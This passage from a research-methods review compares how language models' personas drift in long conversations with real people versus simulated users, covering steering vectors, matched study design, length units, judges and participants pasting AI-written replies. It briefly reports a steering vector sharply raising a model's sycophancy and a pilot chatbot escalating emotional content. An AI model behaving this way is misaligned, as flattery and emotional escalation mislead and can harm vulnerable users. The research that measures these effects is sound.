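| Fang and colleagues | 981 | About 149 on average | The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day | Unclear |
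| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 75–100 | 15–20 minutes | None, summaries or a fixed survey profile |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 who finished | About 200 or more | At least 10 minutes | Left to the Replika app |
| Hwang and colleagues | 110 at the start | Unclear (four chats) | Unclear | Earlier chat logs |
| Park and colleagues | 1,052 | About 120 | About 120 minutes | Not applicable (one interview) |

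Three hours of conversation spread over four weeks is a very different test of drift from three hours in one sitting. A model's weights don't change while people talk with it, so drift can carry over from one turn to the next only through the model's context, which is the text it reads before each reply. If the next day's chat starts with an empty context, any drift from the previous day is gone.

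A participant who has 20 sessions of 10 turns each has 200 turns in total, but the model ends up with all 200 in its context only if every session continues the same conversation. If each session starts a new conversation, the model never has more than 10 turns in its context. The longest coding session in *ContextEcho* ran to 1,242 turns. A person could exceed that total in 125 separate sessions of 10 turns without ever giving the model a comparably long conversation.

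Many of the daily chats were probably shorter than even the 15-turn conversations in the Assistant Axis study by Lu and colleagues. The 300,000 messages in Fang and colleagues' study average about 11 per person per day, or five or six turns if the total counts both sides of the conversation. At the same pace, the 15-to-20-minute sessions in Akbulut and colleagues' study would have lasted 15 to 20 turns. This estimate is crude because the message count mixes typing with speech, but it suggests that only the longer sessions reached 15 turns, where Lu and colleagues stopped measuring.

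How much this matters depends on what causes the drift. If the latest user message largely sets the target model's position, as the Assistant Axis results suggest, then a person who confides in the model on day 20 could move it a long way within a few turns, and short sessions would be a reasonable place to look for that. If the model drifts because its attention to its instructions weakens as the text grows, short sessions that each start fresh can't show it, however many there are. In that case, finding no drift in a multi-session study would not be evidence about a long conversation.

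In Kirk and colleagues' memory group, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and the software added the summaries to the target model's instructions on later days. The summaries covered facts about the user, the advice the model had given and anything it had said about its own identity. If the model claimed on Monday to love hiking, that claim could be in its instructions on Tuesday, so a persona could build up across sessions even though the rest of Monday's conversation was gone. A summary is unlikely to preserve the tone of the earlier replies or the length of the conversation.

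Study Bot comes closer to a continuous conversation, because Hwang and colleagues gave it the actual logs of earlier chats. Its context window held 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and each reply could use at most 200. If a typical user message took 70 tokens, the window would have room for nearly 120 turns, possibly enough for all four chats. But the software supplied the old logs as part of the user's input, and a model may treat a record of what it said last week differently from its own replies earlier in the same conversation.

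Participants also remember earlier sessions. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people made about three personal disclosures per conversation, and that number rose by 0.16 with each session even when the model had no memory. It rose by about 0.25 per session when the model received summaries. Since emotional disclosure can cause drift, even a model with no memory could drift further in later sessions because the person had become more open. The faster rise with memory comes from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple tests, so it needs to be replicated.

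### Two hours with an AI interviewer

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each in a single sitting. The interviewer used a script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study. The script begins with the participant's life story and goes on to subjects such as experiences of arrest. A speech model read the questions aloud, another model transcribed the answers, and GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on.

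Park and colleagues collected the interviews to simulate the people in them. In the current version of the work, Claude Opus 5.5 read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to a standard social survey. It was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% when it had only demographic details. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. An interview could therefore help researchers build a better simulated partner, although predicting survey answers is very different from writing the messages a person would send. The interview may not need to last two hours, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

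The interviews show that a research team can have a thousand people each complete a two-hour conversation with an AI. They are a weak test of drift, though, because the AI mostly followed a script and wrote only the follow-up questions itself. The topic also changed during the interview, so a warmer follow-up in the second hour could be a response to a sadder topic rather than drift.

The interviews also produced surprisingly little text. The average transcript had 6,491 words, or somewhat under 9,000 tokens at the usual rate of about four tokens to three words. Study Bot's context window could have held three such transcripts. When GPT-5.2 played the user in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, it wrote about a third as many words in an average conversation. A conversation that feels very long to a participant may give the model only a modest amount to read, so two hours of human conversation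 may still be much shorter than a long simulated one.

The more recent *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did measure the model's behaviour, and compared human with simulated partners. In its 15 studies, five AI interviewers questioned 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity or the use of AI at work. The same interviewers also questioned simulated participants, each with invented memories and settings for traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose. Model judges scored the interviewers on, among other things, how well they adapted to answers, how many leading questions they asked and how often they offered encouragement. Scores from the simulated interviews had an average correlation of 0.86 with those from the human interviews across 12 measures of interview quality, which also covered the participants' answers and experience.

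That is a better result for simulation than most of the matched comparisons so far, and three experts also found the simulated participants as realistic as the human ones. One likely reason is that Ivey and colleagues used survey answers from the people in the human studies to set the mix of traits among the simulated participants, which a researcher can't do before running the live sessions. As with Wang and Hu's simulated users, the scores themselves can have large errors even when the correlation is high.

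The study's method could be adapted to measure drift, though the study didn't look for it. Ivey and colleagues cut each transcript into ten-turn excerpts, scored each one for how coherent and adaptive the interviewer was, and averaged the scores. Plotting the scores in order instead would show whether they changed over the course of each interview, with people and with simulated participants. Coherence and adaptiveness are closer to skill than to character, but a judge could score the same excerpts for persona.

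### Holding the persona steady

Kirk and colleagues had good reason to prevent drift, because they were measuring how people respond to a warm or a cold model. If participants could talk a cold model into being friendly, the comparison would be less clear. The researchers therefore set the persona inside the model instead of describing it in a prompt.

They began with pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. From these they learned a steering vector, *v*, a list of numbers to add to the model's activations. Training adjusted *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During the experiment, the activations *h* at one of the model's middle layers became

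*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

where λ, the strength and direction of the steering, was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Lu and colleagues use a direction like this mainly to read off the model's persona, while Kirk and colleagues used one to set it. A prompted persona depends on the model continuing to follow an instruction near the start of the text. The vector acts on the activations throughout the text, so it doesn't recede as the conversation grows, and the user can't tell the model to ignore it.

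Kirk and colleagues tested whether the steering would hold by simulating users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation. Some asked the model to talk like a close friend, others to act more like a tool. Personas set by a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Llama without steering shifted about as easily as the prompted models, so the stability came from the steering vector.

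The figure of 0.25 comes from a test at λ = ±1.5, a stronger setting than any in the month-long or single-session trial. Those trials stayed between −1 and 1 because the model did worse on standard benchmarks outside that range. The effect of a weaker setting presumably holds up less well under pressure. A single blunt request is also a different kind of pressure from four weeks of friendly conversation, and this test, too, used a simulated user rather than a person.

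Each week of the trial, participants rated whether the AI seemed more like a tool or a friend. Those with a warm version placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale, and the ratings did not change significantly over the month. This is some indirect evidence that the persona held steady, but the ratings could also have stayed the same because people never revised their first impression.

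Besides changing the model's warmth, steering raised its score on a sycophancy benchmark from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. A researcher who steers a model to keep one trait fixed therefore has to expect other traits to shift during the conversation.

### What the transcripts could show about the model

The unaltered version of Llama in Kirk and colleagues' study is the best place to look for drift. About 400 people talked with it, for a total of nearly 8,000 conversations if everyone attended every session. Its weights are public, and it is from the same family as Llama 3.3 70B, one of the target models in the Assistant Axis study. Someone with the transcripts and the original prompts could run the text through the model again and record the activations at every turn. They could then compute the axis for this version of Llama and plot the same kind of curve as Lu and colleagues,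 with real people as the users.

Random assignment would make the curves easier to interpret. Half of these people talked about their personal lives and half about policy, so researchers could check whether emotional conversations with people make the model drift more, as therapy-like ones did with simulated partners. About 200 people talked to a model with no memory. It started each day in the same state, so any change between the first week and the fourth would have to come from what the participants wrote, including their choice of topics. If the model with memory changed more, the extra change would come from the summaries, either directly or through their effect on the participant.

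This would give the human half of a matched comparison. Researchers would then need to run simulated partners with the same Llama version, topics and session lengths. They can still do that because Llama's weights are open, whereas a commercial app such as Replika may have changed since people used it.

Researchers can use the steered conversations to check a model judge. If the vector held the persona still, the judge should find little drift. If it reports a steady decline, it is probably reacting to the users' messages or to changes of topic, and researchers should then distrust its scores for the unaltered model as well. But the decline could be real if the vector held less firmly with people than in the simulated test. Researchers would therefore want to compare the judge's scores for the steered model with the model's activations before deciding whether the judge or the vector is at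 fault.

Fang and colleagues also assigned topics at random, and the participants in their text condition used ChatGPT with its default behavior. Scoring those chats would show whether GPT-4o stays closer to its usual character on impersonal topics than on personal ones. Outside researchers would have to use judges for the scoring, since GPT-4o's weights are not public. The chats were so short that finding little or no difference would reveal little about what happens by turn 15. Some of the heaviest users talked for much longer, so their chats would be more informative about length, but these users chose to talk more and may differ from other people in what they say.

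Before their main experiment on how people respond to advice, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 participants, read the conversations, and found that the model escalated the emotional content in some of them. They rewrote its instructions for every group, then ran further internal tests to check that the change had worked. This was sensible given the study's purpose, but the 4,960 conversations in the main experiment probably show less escalation than the original instructions would have produced. The pilot transcripts may be more useful for studying drift. A judge could score them turn by turn to see whether the escalation grew during a conversation or was there from the first reply.

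In the same study, participants in the memory group were less willing to take the model's advice than those in the group without personalisation even at the first session, when the model had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's instructions on how to personalise, which were already in place, may explain the difference. A simple comparison of averages would therefore mix the effect of memory with that of the prompt's wording, so anyone scoring the transcripts for the effect of memory should compare how each group changed after the first session.

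Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end to ask participants for permission to collect their Replika chats, so that people would write naturally. The logs are valuable for their realism, but they come only from participants who agreed, and the researchers had no control over the app's persona.

The records from Hwang and colleagues could help show whether paid participants talk like ordinary users. The people invited to talk with Study Bot had already shared logs of several sessions with their own companion chatbots, so researchers could compare how much the same person disclosed in each setting, and how soon. The comparison would be limited because the chatbots differed and people may have withheld their most private conversations or left the study. Still, a large difference in disclosure before the chatbot's first reply would be hard to attribute to its replies in that session, and would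 suggest that being in a study changes what people disclose.

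## How is a live session made comparable with a simulated one?

In a matched comparison, only the partner should differ, so that researchers can attribute a gap in the scores to whoever wrote the user's messages. Giving human and simulated partners the same task is not enough. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with simulated participants based on GPT-4o. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the simulator, and hints of bias in the people too. They present the mismatches as problems of study design rather than as a judgment on simulation itself.

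### Fixing the conditions

Researchers first give the target model the same setup in live and simulated sessions. This includes the exact version, the system prompt (instructions given before the conversation), any memory of earlier chats, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of words. If the model's weights aren't open, the company may change or withdraw it, so it is safer to run live and simulated sessions on the same days than to collect all the human data first. Chat software may also drop the oldest messages once a conversation gets long, so researchers should save the exact text that the model received before each reply.

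A study also needs a rule for handling technical faults. In PRISM-X, about 6.7% of conversations had a generation error. An error in the first reply lowered a participant's rating of the model by about 56 points out of 100, while the most popular model was rated only about 6 points above the standard one. When Kirk and colleagues compared people with twins, they left out the rounds in which the human conversation had an error. In a two-hour session, a participant who sees the model fail may write differently for a long time afterwards.

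In PRISM-X, each simulated twin's conversation ran for as many turns as the conversation of the person it was modeled on. Without a rule like this, scores at late turns would compare the people who chose to stay with simulators that don't drop out from boredom. But matching the lengths means the comparison can't show whether a simulator would have stopped at a realistic point by itself.

Researchers also have to choose the simulator's sampling settings, and people have no equivalent settings to match. Kirk and colleagues ran their twins at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its likeliest words nearly every time. This may partly explain why the twins were similar to one another.

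### Which simulator?

A generic simulator receives only the topic and an instruction to act as a human user. A twin also receives a profile of one participant, which should be based on a survey taken before the session. If researchers wrote the profile from the live transcript, it would include information about where the conversation went.

Giving a simulator a more detailed persona doesn't guarantee a closer match to real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares generic simulators with ones given a persona suited to the task, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes. With such a persona, GPT-5.2 wrote more than three times as many words per conversation. The gap between simulated and real users in the kinds of personal detail they mentioned grew from 58.0 to 91.5, where 0 would mean no gap, and it also grew for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3. A model invented these personas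 to fit the tasks, so profiles of actual participants might do better. But a simulator given a profile may still bring up far too much of it, and in a supportive conversation the extra disclosure could itself change the target model's behavior. Running simulators with and without a profile would show how much the measured drift depends on it.

Researchers can also give the simulator the participant's opening message. Both conversations then start with the same words, and the target model's first replies should score the same apart from chance. If they don't, something in the setup differs. The drawback is that the simulator no longer chooses how to begin, and the PRISM-X twins differed from people partly in preferring safe subjects.

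Kirk and colleagues also tried this version, and it didn't make the twins better at predicting preferences. The twins' overall ranking even swapped the two least popular models. The shared opening is useful as a common baseline, but these results give little reason to expect it to make the simulator more lifelike. A test of simulated partners as researchers normally use them should leave it out, because an ordinary simulation has no participant to supply an opening.

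Examples of human writing may make simulated sessions a little more comparable with live ones. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes simulated board-game players whose prompts included 14 example messages from people. When these players asked for a solution, the assistant tended to give the correct answer, as it did with people. But the simulations did not reproduce the pattern the researchers had found when people thought aloud, and the simulated players were more likely than people to name exact positions on the board.

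A twin's traits can also change during the conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks with one of two health coaches. The simulator may take on the traits of a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or those of a less active man if the coach speaks in general terms. A real participant would have the same body and history with either coach. These changes matter most when a study compares several target models, because each model could end up with a different kind of user.

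To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about traits that the conversation could not have changed. They then compare the answers after different conversations using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |*p*ₐ(*z*) − *p*ᵦ(*z*)|

Here *p*ₐ(*z*) and *p*ᵦ(*z*) are the shares of runs that give the answer *z* after a conversation with model A or model B. If a twin claims to live alone in 40% of its runs with A and 70% of its runs with B, the distance is 0.30. Small samples produce some distance by chance. Writing the missing fact into the twin's profile can keep its answer steady. Lin and colleagues found that adding details relevant to the experiment reduced the bias, while less relevant details gave inconsistent results and sometimes made it worse.

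### Turns, words or minutes

To compare a live and a simulated conversation at the same point, researchers need to choose whether to measure that point in turns, words or minutes. The choice can reverse the result because people write much shorter messages than simulators do. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, the real users and the GPT-5.2 simulators with personas both averaged 7.01 turns per conversation, but the people wrote about 21 words per message and the simulators about 300.

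In an invented example, a person writes 25 words per message, a twin writes 125, and the target model always replies with 175. Each turn adds 200 words to the person's conversation and 300 to the twin's. The person needs three minutes per turn, two to read and think and one to type.

A simulator may finish the whole conversation in a few minutes, so its running time is of little use. Researchers can instead estimate how long a person would have needed to write the same messages. At 25 words a minute, the twin's message would take five minutes to type, bringing the turn to seven minutes. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a related conversion for simulated cooking and household tasks. It assigns each step a real duration, such as 1.2 seconds to walk one meter, and converts the assistant's delay in answering into a number of steps.

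Now suppose that the persona score falls by 0.5 points per turn with the person and 0.75 points per turn with the twin.

| Point of comparison | Person's turn | Fall with the person | Twin's turn | Fall with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 turns | 12 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 3,600 words | 18 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 84 minutes | 28 | 14 | 12 | 9 |

Comparing the same two conversations gives different results depending on how their length is measured. Measured in turns, the model drifts further with the simulated twin than with the person. Measured in words, there is no difference, and measured in minutes, the model drifts further with the person.

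The best unit for measuring a session's length depends on what the researchers think causes the drift. If the model's attention to its instructions weakens as text accumulates, they should count words or, preferably, tokens. Turns make more sense if each user message adds to the drift, and they allow a comparison with the curves Lu and colleagues published. Minutes suit practical questions, such as what happens to someone who talks with a chatbot all evening.

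A simulated conversation may also progress further per turn than a live one. In an example from *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), GPT-4.1 continued a product meeting from a real transcript. The simulated speakers covered several topics and ended the meeting within 30 turns, while people often need many turns to make progress. Researchers should therefore choose one unit in advance and also report results for the other two.

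### Measuring on a copy of the conversation

If researchers asked the target model about its character in the chat, they would disturb the live session. The participant might work out what the study is about and start testing the model. The questions and answers would also stay in the model's context and could pull it back toward its usual persona.

In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) copied the dialogue at turns 3, 6 and 9 and gave the model a questionnaire in the copy. The original conversation then continued without the questionnaire or the answers, so neither could affect later turns. Their conversations were all simulated, but the method works equally well with a person, who need not know about the copy until the researchers explain the study.

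If the model is frozen, the researchers can test it after the participant has gone home. The saved text is enough to restart the conversation from any turn, so they can add checkpoints later or place them by word count instead of turn count. They can't copy the participant, so questions about the person's mood or tiredness are better asked before and after the session.

The choice of questions also matters, because a study that asked only for the model's name could miss nearly all the drift. *ContextEcho* compares a model's answers after a coding session with its answers after filler text, which helps separate the effect of the session's content from that of its length. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 points for relational questions but only 0.09 for plain identity questions such as "What is your name?"

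Researchers can measure the persona from activations without asking any questions, but the result could depend on which direction they measure. Lu and colleagues tried a second direction, the one along which their roles varied most, and again found drift most often in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Some of those conversations started lower on the scale, so researchers should report the starting level as well as the change.

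### When the model adapts to its partner

If the target model drifts further with twins than with people, it may simply have responded to what the twins wrote, as the models in PRISM-X seem to have done.

Whether to adjust the scores for differences in partner style, such as message length or self-disclosure, depends on the question. If researchers want to know whether simulated partners produce the right drift curve, adjusting would hide the fault that makes the simulator misleading, because the partner's style is part of what they are testing. But the unadjusted gap does not show how stable the model itself is, since a model that looks stable with people may only have had easier conversations.

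Researchers can make live and simulated sessions more comparable by asking the model the same questions in a copy of each conversation. After an hour with either partner, the model receives an identical message, so any remaining difference has to come from the earlier conversation. However, a fixed question may pull the model back to its assistant persona for that one answer, and the score would then understate the drift that the user saw.

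Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with assigned personas. When a simulated partner chatted freely, judges' scores for personas of students with strong ADHD symptoms fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale. When fixed prompts about lessons, group work and homework replaced the partner, the scores fell by only 0.1. The researchers caution that such prompts can bring out the traits they are meant to measure, and that a free conversation may offer fewer occasions to show them. The 4.0-point fall may therefore not mean that the model had lost its persona.

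A drift study needs to score the model's ordinary replies, since these are what the user experienced. It also needs to score the model's answers to fixed questions asked in both live and simulated sessions, to measure how much of the difference between the two kinds of session remains when the next message is the same.

### What the raters can see

Raters should receive the human and simulated transcripts mixed in random order, without labels. Typing errors and short fragments may still reveal which transcripts are human, and a rater who expects simulated conversations to be strange may look harder for drift in them. Even if a rater never thinks about the source, the same reply may seem warmer next to a curt message than next to an effusive one.

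A model judge's scores can also depend on conversation length. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851, compared with 0.772 for a reference set of user messages. The simulated conversations usually had more turns, and on the two qualities least sensitive to length, the scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. That judge scored the users, but one that scores the target model may have the same weakness.

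One remedy is to show raters only the model's replies. This removes the most obvious clues to whether a session was live or simulated, along with the contrast between the two styles. It also removes context that a fair rating may need. If a user asks for a story told by a pirate, a rater who sees only the reply may mistake the pirate's voice for persona drift. The replies can still reveal the source, for example by quoting the user. Researchers could instead replace each user message with a short summary in a uniform style, but the summary may leave out a joke that explains the reply.

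Researchers can check how well the masking works by having raters score some excerpts both with and without the user's messages and guess whether the partner was a person or a simulation. If the gap in scores between people and twins changes when the messages appear, the raters are either using context they needed or reacting to the user's style. Reading the excerpts where the two scores differ most should help show which.

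Testing the judge before any live session is also worthwhile. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how remembered facts about a user change a model's reasoning, tests its measure with additions that should have no effect, such as extra punctuation, and with major life events, which should have a large effect. Researchers could test a persona judge by adding typing errors to the user's side of a finished transcript and leaving the model's replies unchanged, which should not affect the score. They could also swap in replies that are plainly out of character, which should lower the score sharply.

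### A two-hour session from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know whether simulated partners exaggerate drift in supportive conversations. They choose Llama 3.3 70B, give it no system prompt and no memory, and recruit 30 people for two hours each. They score the persona from 0 to 100, where 100 is the ordinary assistant.

1. Before the first session, the researchers register their analysis in public. The main result will be how much further the score falls with twins than with people between turn 1 and turn 40. They set an equivalence margin of 5 points, which means that they agree to treat any smaller difference as unimportant. The plan also sets rules for errors and for sessions that end early.
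2. Each person fills in a profile and then talks with the model about something that is on their mind. At three minutes per turn, two hours allow 40 turns.
3. On the same day, a twin receives the person's profile, topic instructions and opening message. The target model writes a new first reply, and the conversation runs for as many turns as the person's did. The researchers also run a generic simulator with the same opening, and twins without it.
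4. The researchers copy every conversation at turns 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40. At each checkpoint they save the model's latest three replies, or its only reply at turn 1, and put the same three questions to the copy.
5. The 60 conversations in the main comparison yield 480 sets of replies and 480 sets of answers. Three model judges score all of them with the user's messages masked, and human raters score a random tenth.

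Registration matters here because three units of length, two kinds of simulator, two ways to open the conversation and two ways to show it to raters make 24 versions of the main result. Researchers who saw all 24 before choosing one could easily persuade themselves that the most striking version was the most sensible.

For each pair *i*, the main result is

*E*ᵢ = (*T*ᵢ,₁ − *T*ᵢ,₄₀) − (*P*ᵢ,₁ − *P*ᵢ,₄₀)

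where *T* is the score of the model's replies with the twin and *P* is the score with the person. A positive value means that the twin exaggerated the drift. Leins and colleagues also measured change from the first checkpoint, having found no overall difference there among their six conditions. Starting at turn 1 is useful because any drift before the first checkpoint drops out of the calculation.

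The table shows invented averages for the 30 pairs, on the assumption that everyone reaches turn 40. A real table would also give the number of conversations at each checkpoint.

| Turn | Replies: people | Replies: twins | Extra fall with twins | Fixed questions: people | Fixed questions: twins | Extra fall with twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| 5 | 87 | 82 | 5 | 91 | 90 | 1 |
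| 10 | 85 | 77 | 8 | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| 15 | 84 | 74 | 10 | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| 20 | 82 | 72 | 10 | 89 | 87 | 2 |
| 25 | 81 | 70 | 11 | 89 | 86 | 3 |
| 30 | 80 | 69 | 11 | 88 | 86 | 2 |
| 40 | 78 | 67 | 11 | 87 | 84 | 3 |

The scores of the model's replies fell by 12 points with people and 23 with twins, so the average of *E* is 11. If *E* has a standard deviation of 15 points across the 30 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 16.6. The whole interval is above the margin of 5, so the researchers can report that the twins exaggerated the drift by an amount that matters.

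For the fixed questions, the extra fall was 3 points, and a standard deviation of 9 points gives an interval from −0.4 to 6.4. This interval includes both zero and values above the margin, so the researchers could claim neither a difference nor equivalence. Still, the smaller gap suggests that much of the extra drift depended on what the twins were writing at the time.

The researchers then repeat the comparison in words and in minutes, using the message lengths and typing speed from the earlier example. People's conversations reach 8,000 words at turn 40, and the twins' reach it at about turn 27, where the extra fall is about 8 points. In two hours of estimated time, the twins reach only turn 17, where the extra fall is about 5 points, right at the margin. The twins exaggerate the drift in all three units, but when measured in minutes, the exaggeration may be too small to matter.

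If the model's replies fell by only 15 points with the generic simulator, most of the exaggeration would seem to come from the profiles. The researchers could then try shortening the profiles before giving up on simulated partners for this kind of conversation.

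## Who takes part, and what does a session cost?

Kirk et al., Akbulut et al. and Seshadri et al. all recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. A research team posts a study with a reward and an expected duration, and can restrict it by age, country or first language. Eligible people can join until the study is full. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau et al. (2026) counted 101,954 active workers in the United States and 53,504 in the United Kingdom. A team that pays enough and offers a choice of times should have little trouble finding 30 people for a two-hour conversation.

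Narrower groups are harder to find. Seshadri and colleagues wanted about 40 people for each combination of age and dialect, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. In Nigeria, where Prolific was of limited use, they relied on participants to recruit others.

Panels also let researchers match a sample to a census. For the original PRISM project, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples of 300 in the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the national mix of age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 further country studies to include people elsewhere. Quotas do little for a study of 30 people, because a group that makes up 4% of the population gets one place. A small drift study benefits more from selecting participants by how they use chatbots.

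Earlier participants are especially useful in a matched comparison because the team already has their profiles and can write the simulated twins before the live sessions begin. But only 35% of the PRISM participants came back after two years, so a team that wanted 30 of them would need to invite about 85. In the single-session trial by Kirk and colleagues, 86.5% came back after a month. People who return may be those who enjoyed the first study, though they don't necessarily use chatbots more. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 earlier participants for more data, the 425 who agreed had started about as many ChatGPT conversations per day as the rest.

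In a laboratory, staff can see the screen, keep phones out of the room and step in if someone becomes upset. But people behave differently there. Online participants in Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often browsed other websites during the survey, but when the researchers tried it out in person with 88 student volunteers, they didn't see this. Someone who confides in a chatbot late at night may not do so in a laboratory during the day. A laboratory also excludes anyone who can't travel to it.

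### Panelists and people who choose to talk for hours

Many panelists take part in studies routinely. Sehgal and colleagues analyzed the records of 408 people who had made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, or about 1,750 each. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of Prolific participants in which 40% had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. Someone with that routine may treat a two-hour conversation as a long job to get through, whereas someone who talks with a chatbot for two hours unpaid has their own reason to continue.

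Panelists know chatbots well. In a survey of 500 by Sehgal and colleagues, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32% used it daily. By comparison, 24% of US adults use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). But Sehgal and colleagues drew the 500 from a larger sample of people who mostly lived in the United Kingdom, where over half of adults report using AI daily, according to a survey that Akbulut and colleagues cite. It is therefore unclear whether panelists use AI more than the public does.

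For a study of drift, what people use chatbots for probably matters more than how often they use them. In the UK sample for the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. A random group of 30 would include about one of these daily users. Researchers worried about people who confide in a chatbot every evening should therefore recruit them on purpose. If Prolific's UK pool resembles that sample, it has about 2,100 such people, and researchers could find some with a short paid questionnaire. Even then, the researchers would choose when and for how long these people talked.

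### When another model writes the messages

A participant can paste the target model's replies into ChatGPT and send back the answers it writes. The target model is then talking to another simulated partner instead of a person, and the researchers never see that partner's prompt.

Participants who let another model write their messages do more damage than ordinary noise, because they make simulated partners seem more like people than they are. In the invented two-hour study, the persona score fell by 12 points with people and 23 with simulated twins. If three of the 30 people let another model write everything, and that model moved the target model as far as the twins did, the average fall with "people" would be 13.1 points, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to 9.9.

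Using AI to answer study questions seems uncommon on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because their 408 participants, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, donated their chat histories and Prolific records. The researchers looked for exchanges that happened during a study and supplied at least part of an answer. Although 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT this way at least once, it affected only 1% of submissions, and the rate didn't rise over three years. 21 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The histories covered only ChatGPT, and three-quarters of these people also used other chatbots, so the researchers could have missed some AI use.

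Figures are higher in studies limited to tasks with written answers. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Asher, Gold and colleagues examined typing records from 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had probably used AI or another outside source for their answers. Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 participants in a five-minute Prolific survey. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of German respondents said they used AI to write or choose answers on Prolific.

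A live session is long, consists mostly of writing and should pay well. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants used AI more often in longer and better-paid studies, so their average of 1% is probably too low for live sessions. At the 9% rate, about three of 30 participants would send messages that weren't their own. Participants may have less reason to use AI in a free conversation, because it has no right answers and a bored participant can type "ok" faster than they can paste a reply. A minimum message length would rule out such short replies and could encourage pasting.

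The choice of panel makes a much larger difference. When Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, they flagged 83.7% of participants. If that share of people in the invented study let a model write everything, the 11-point gap would shrink to 1.8 points. That is well within the 5-point equivalence margin, so the researchers could easily conclude that simulated partners were as good as people, even though few participants had written their own messages.

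Some researchers also worry about AI agents that complete a whole study without a person. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for these agents in surveys from 13 suppliers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the team flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the suppliers, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Gordon thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, because the answers were much worse than a chatbot's.

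Prolific funded that work and employs two of the authors. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate survey data, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released its detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* describes separate tests on seven platforms, which also differed widely.

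### How well can researchers detect it?

Typing records are the most useful evidence of AI use. Asher and colleagues used a tool that flags anyone who pastes text or presses too few keys for the length of their answer. A researcher then compares the keystrokes with the answer to see whether the person could have typed it. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, as well as those who pasted something for every open question. They note that they didn't know who had used AI, so nobody can say how often these rules are wrong. A typing record would also miss someone who retypes an answer from a phone.

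Other signs are weaker, even when they look accurate. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched browser tabs at least as many times as the survey had open questions. This rule agreed with their main method for 79.9% of participants. But the main method flagged only 46 of the 199, so a rule that flagged no one would have agreed for 77%. Two researchers who read the answers judged that 11 of those 46 had written their own. On Prolific, every participant denied using AI, including the five flagged from their typing records.

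Software that detects AI-written text won't help much either. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that such detectors are meant for long texts, and people's chat messages often have only about 20 words.

Researchers can also stop participants from pasting. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% left no typing record, perhaps because they had disabled the survey's code. Some answers still read like a chatbot's. Xu and Malkin didn't try the block on Prolific, where it might work better. Asking people not to use AI is easier. They flagged four of 50 Prolific participants without such a request and none of 50 with it. The difference is encouraging but too small to show that the request worked.

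Participants also paste text for good reasons, such as to show the model an upsetting email, so it seems better to allow pasting and record it. It is suspicious when a participant copies the target model's reply, leaves the window and comes back with a finished answer. Researchers could register a rule in advance to keep the conversation up to the first such answer and discard the rest.

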